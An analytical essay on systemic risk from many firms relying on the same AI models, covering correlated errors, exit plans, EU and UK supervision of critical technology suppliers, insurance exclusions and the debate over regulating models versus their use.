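Firms can reduce correlated failures by using different models, but only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that buying models from two companies does not guarantee this.

A bank can test how many of one model's mistakes a second model would catch by running both on old loan applications whose outcomes it knows. Suppose each model misjudges 500 of 10,000 applications. If their errors were independent, they would have about 25 in common, and the second model would catch 95% of the first one's mistakes. If they have 300 in common, the second model catches only 40%. The test avoids much of the dispute over how to measure monoculture, because the bank only needs to know how often the second model catches the first one's mistakes, not why the models agree.

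A test across a whole sector would need a supervisor, who could send the same fictitious applications to 40 banks and count how many good applicants every bank rejects. The banks would have to spend time processing these applications, but no bank can tell from its own decisions alone which applicants all the others also reject.

Using a variety of models raises the average error rate when one model is better than the others. If the best model is wrong 5% of the time and the next best 6%, moving half of a sector to the second one raises the average error rate to 5.5%. The sector then makes 10% more mistakes overall but fewer on its worst day. This is worthwhile only if simultaneous failures do much more harm than separate ones. A single bank has little reason to accept the extra mistakes, since most of the benefit goes to others, so a supervisor would have to require banks to use different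 models or pay them to do so.

Human reviewers help most when they decide before they see the model's answer, because people tend to favour a suggestion they have already read. Reviewing every case this way would cost as much as having no model. A bank could instead have its staff decide one application in 50 without the model and compare their decisions with the model's. Human review is not a fully independent check, because people may share some of the models' biases.

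Other financial safeguards work even if no one knows which models investors use. Cecchetti and colleagues propose stronger circuit breakers, changes to the amount of capital and easily sold assets that institutions must hold, and adjustments to central banks' emergency lending. Circuit breakers pause trading, which gives people time to check whether a sudden fall in prices is justified. But investors who need cash can't sell during a pause, and they may rush to sell beforehand if they expect one.

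Such safeguards appeal to supervisors who can't see the shared dependence directly. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks use generative AI. It covers a speech in which ECB President Christine Lagarde warned that AI's growth is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across institutions.

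### Keeping a service running

A firm that depends on a provider needs a plan for losing that provider. DORA requires financial firms to have tested exit plans for the technology services that support their critical functions. The EU's Data Act requires cloud and similar providers to remove obstacles to switching and to help customers move.

A right to switch providers is less useful for AI services than for ordinary storage. Claudia Koon Ghee Wee (2026) points out in *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* that a customer who exports its data from a proprietary AI service may still not have a working substitute. The replacement also has to be tested, and someone has to keep the old service running in the meantime.

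She uses the term "continuity-funding gap" for the difference between the money this takes and the money available in time. When UKCloud, which supplied cloud services to British public bodies, went into liquidation in October 2022, the government provided £20 million in working capital and agreed to cover certain other costs. By February 2023 customers had moved elsewhere, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services. Cyxtera, an American data-centre operator, kept running during its 2023 restructuring after lenders committed up to $200 million.

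Both cases involved infrastructure rather than AI models, and two successes don't show how often such rescues work. A loan also couldn't have restored access in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its newest models.

The most reliable protection is a second service that is already running. Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once, so it doesn't have to start a backup when one fails, but it pays continuously for capacity it may never need. EU clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, are under pressure to diversify their cloud suppliers (Alexander, 2026, *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors*).

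A firm's exit plan can look sound but fail if many firms have the same plan. Suppose 40 banks use one provider, and 30 of them name the same competitor as their substitute. If that competitor has spare capacity for only ten, the other 20 have no working plan. A supervisor can discover this by adding up the plans, then running a stress test in which every bank assumes it loses the same model on the same day. This takes few people and no new technology, so it is probably one of the cheapest measures against cascades.

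### Supervising the suppliers

Financial supervisors used to oversee technology companies mainly through the banks that bought from them. The EU and the UK now also supervise some suppliers directly.

Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, decide which suppliers are critical. Firms have to keep registers of their technology contracts, and ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities began with data from these registers. A supplier must meet all the criteria, as Reed Smith's *DORA designation and oversight of critical third party service providers* explains. They concern:

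- the effect on financial services if the supplier suffered a large-scale failure
- the importance of the financial firms that rely on it
- how far those firms' critical functions depend on it
- how hard it would be to replace

These criteria are much more closely tied to the causes of a cascade than training compute or user numbers are. The third criterion also counts indirect reliance through subcontractors, so a model developer could qualify even if banks use its model only through software bought from other companies. But the authorities can count such a bank only if the bank's register shows which model the software uses.

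Each critical supplier has one of the authorities as its lead overseer, which can demand information, inspect the supplier and issue recommendations. A supplier that refuses information or an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the first half of 2026, the maximum penalty would be about $900,000 a day.

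The recommendations are not binding. A supplier can reject one if it explains why. As a last resort, national authorities can tell banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is weakest for the most important suppliers, because ordering forty banks to stop using a model they can't do without would cause the disruption that supervision is supposed to prevent.

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it (HM Treasury, 2024). It must consider, among other things, how important the supplier's services are to essential activities. The Treasury generally acts on recommendations from the regulators, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*.

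British regulators can make and enforce rules specifically for these suppliers, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Suppliers must tell regulators about planned technology changes and about outages that are still developing, as Pinsent Masons' *‘Critical third parties’ face UK financial services regulation from 2025* describes. If this duty covered model providers, regulators might learn of a major update before banks found that their systems behaved differently.

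| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three EU supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Suppliers designated | 19 in November 2025 | Four in July 2026 and five in November 2026 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
| Main powers | Information, inspections, recommendations, penalties for non-cooperation | Information, reviews of resilience, binding rules |

By early December 2026, neither regime had designated a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are on both lists, but for their cloud businesses. The UK regime covers only the services the financial system depends on, so designating Google's cloud company does not bring all of Google's work with its Gemini models under supervision. Britain's additions in November included BlackRock, Bloomberg and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock,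 Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

At a conference in Paris on 2 December, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the DORA criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs oversight under DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but there is no timetable. A supplier can also apply for designation. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the government designate critical AI and cloud providers. After the first four designations, the committee said the government might need to consider designating specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

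Both regimes are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce outages. They have also been slow. Parliament passed the British law in 2023, the rules took effect in January 2025, and the first designations came 18 months later. AI models change much faster, so a bank's dependence on one could grow and end before a supervisor acted.

The EU authorities also planned to start with only about 30 supervisors (PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*), or fewer than two per supplier. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)).

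Most of the largest suppliers are American. The EU list includes some European subsidiaries, but Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators may still have limited control over cloud providers. A European overseer could ask a provider to give customers more notice before withdrawing a model, but it couldn't have overruled the US government in June.

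Supervision could even make banks less careful if they treat a supplier's designation as proof that the supplier is safe. This is presumably one reason regulators keep repeating that banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers.

### Why insurers fear ten thousand claims at once

Insurance could pay for some of the damage that remains, but it works best when customers have accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will hardly ever have to pay more than about $13 million in a year.

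If all the clients use the same model and only a fault in the model can cause a loss, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs access to nearly $1 billion at all times. If that money costs it 5% a year, it has to charge about $60 million a year in total, six times the expected claims, and many clients would rather go without cover at that price.

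Insurers can spread the risk of earthquakes by insuring houses on several continents, but this approach helps much less with a model that customers on every continent use. An insurer can stop covering the risk, or it can limit its total payment for one event to, say, $200 million, in which case each client in the example recovers only a fifth of its loss.

Some insurers are moving towards the last option. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use these exclusions, so we can't infer from them how many businesses have lost cover. The exclusions also often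 concern lawsuits over what AI produces rather than a firm's own losses in an outage.

An exclusion shifts losses from the insurer to the insured firm without reducing the harm. This gives the firm more reason to keep a backup, but a small firm may go bankrupt. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American insurers excluded terrorism, and Congress agreed to share the largest losses. Governments could do the same for AI, though taxpayers would then carry part of a risk that providers and their customers create. Premiums that depend on whether a client has a tested backup would preserve more of the incentive to keep one, provided the insurer can find out which models the client relies on.

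### Defences that work against any model

Giving defenders early access reduces providers' revenue and uses their computing time. It seems to have helped with widely used software such as Firefox, but the advantage lasts only until attackers get a similar model.

Stronger common defences last longer because they don't depend on which model the attacker has. British cyber officials think ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of the autumn's AI-assisted attacks. Software makers must also act, since a bank can't repair a program it didn't write. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that authorities faced calls in December to act on poor patching by large technology companies and to develop "quick and dirty" answers. In the summer, the EU's three financial authorities had asked for stronger governance and more consistent supervision,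 according to *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

For biological weapons, a comparable defence is to check orders for synthetic DNA. Goemans and colleagues note that the US AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to use suppliers with robust screening. Screening makes an attack harder whether the attacker got instructions from a frontier model, an open model or a library, but it doesn't help against someone who finds a supplier that doesn't check.

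Cloud companies could also look for customers who rent unusual amounts of computing power to search for software flaws. Goemans and colleagues are cautious about this idea. A customer with a legitimate purpose may look the same as an attacker, and it's unclear whether companies could monitor enough activity without breaking privacy law or contracts.

### Regulating models or regulating their use

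One argument for placing duties on models is that a provider can repair a shared fault more cheaply than its customers can. Suppose 50,000 companies have products that misread dates because of a fault in the same model. If each spends $10,000 on a workaround, the total is $500 million, while the provider might correct the model for $1 million. Most of the companies couldn't retrain it themselves. Duties on models are even more important for dangerous capabilities, because a criminal won't follow the rules for hospitals or banks.

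The other side argues that harm depends on how people use a model. A date error that loses a pupil a few marks at school can injure a patient if it appears in a prescription. A provider can't know every customer's procedures, but a hospital regulator can require a pharmacist to check the dose. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, also prefer resilience to attempts to control the technology, because resilience helps even when predictions about the technology are wrong. Cecchetti and colleagues likewise stress that financial regulation can't reach AI itself, and that externalities arise from how investors and financial firms use it.

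Goemans and colleagues, of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, give a more technical reason why rules on models aren't enough. Such rules are based on the assumption that what a model can do depends mainly on the compute and data used to train it. But extra time and tools can improve its results after training, and so can secret data that its developer never had.

A developer that tests only the bare model before release could miss abilities that the model gains from using more tokens or tools. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw.

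Goemans and colleagues argue that as models become more capable, people use them more widely, and the models and agents interact. They think this diffusion and interaction can produce a "collective capability" that nobody can predict by examining one model. They give monoculture and cascading failures as examples.

This seems right, because testing a model can show how often it misreads dates, but not how many banks will adopt it, whether they all check its work in the same way, or whether they can replace it. Two identical models could have very different systemic effects if one had ten users and the other supported half the country's payments. The paper doesn't measure these effects, though, and says that even their current size is hard to establish.

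Goemans and colleagues propose several additions to model rules. Builders of unusually capable systems could test them as model developers do. Regulators could look at how a whole company manages risk, rather than at each of its models. Agents could have identifiers and limits on what they may do, so that people can trace a chain of bad orders to its source. They also recommend making society more resilient to harms that the other measures miss.

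Goemans and colleagues want to complement model rules, not replace them. One objection is that regulators should concentrate on the model because it limits what any system built on it can do. Big Sleep, for example, used a strong model. Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous results, even if the very best results still need a frontier model.

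Another objection is that the paper's alternatives are impractical, since thousands of companies build AI products and regulators can't examine them all. The paper concedes that some of these difficulties may be insurmountable, but argues for preparing now instead of waiting for model rules to fail. This part of the argument calls for some caution, because Google DeepMind would benefit if more responsibility moved to the companies that build on its models. But the proposal to oversee whole companies would increase Google DeepMind's own burden.

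Responsibility for most of these failures can sensibly be divided according to who is able to act. The provider can correct a fault in the model, the hospital can decide what the model may do without a doctor, and only a supervisor can see that every hospital chose the same provider. The two sides disagree most about costs, because each wants the other to pay for the checking.

### Could strict rules increase concentration?

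Safety rules can concentrate the market, which would worsen the shared dependence the rules are meant to reduce. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.03% of annual revenue for a provider with $30 billion, but 20% for one with $50 million. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that licences or entry requirements may favour established companies, and that oversight can turn into box-ticking.

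Uniform tests could also make models more alike, including in how they handle what the tests leave out, if every provider trains its models to pass the same ones. For example, if a test contains only dates in American order, every provider has a reason to handle those well and little reason to work on other date formats. Nobody has shown that official tests have made models fail together, but the mechanism is plausible.

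Regulators can reduce this risk by changing the questions regularly, keeping some secret and letting several evaluators design their own tests. This makes results somewhat harder to compare, and a provider may find it hard to dispute a result when it can't see the questions. Combining a common minimum test with varied additional ones seems a reasonable compromise.

Exempting small companies from most duties, as California does, also helps, but a small company can still have a dangerous model. A regulator could instead pay for part of the testing, so that a small developer doesn't have to choose between safety and staying in business.

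Supporters of strict rules can also reply that training a frontier model costs far more than testing it, so the rules are not the main reason there are so few providers. This argument is convincing for the largest developers, but less so for companies that adapt existing models, whose products might otherwise give banks and hospitals more variety.

Supplier supervision is less likely to keep small competitors out, because its costs begin only once the financial system depends on a company. But banks may come to prefer suppliers that a regulator inspects, and AI companies' interest in joining suggests that some of them see an advantage in being supervised. If so, regulators would need to make sure that banks can still buy from a smaller provider without doing all the inspecting themselves.
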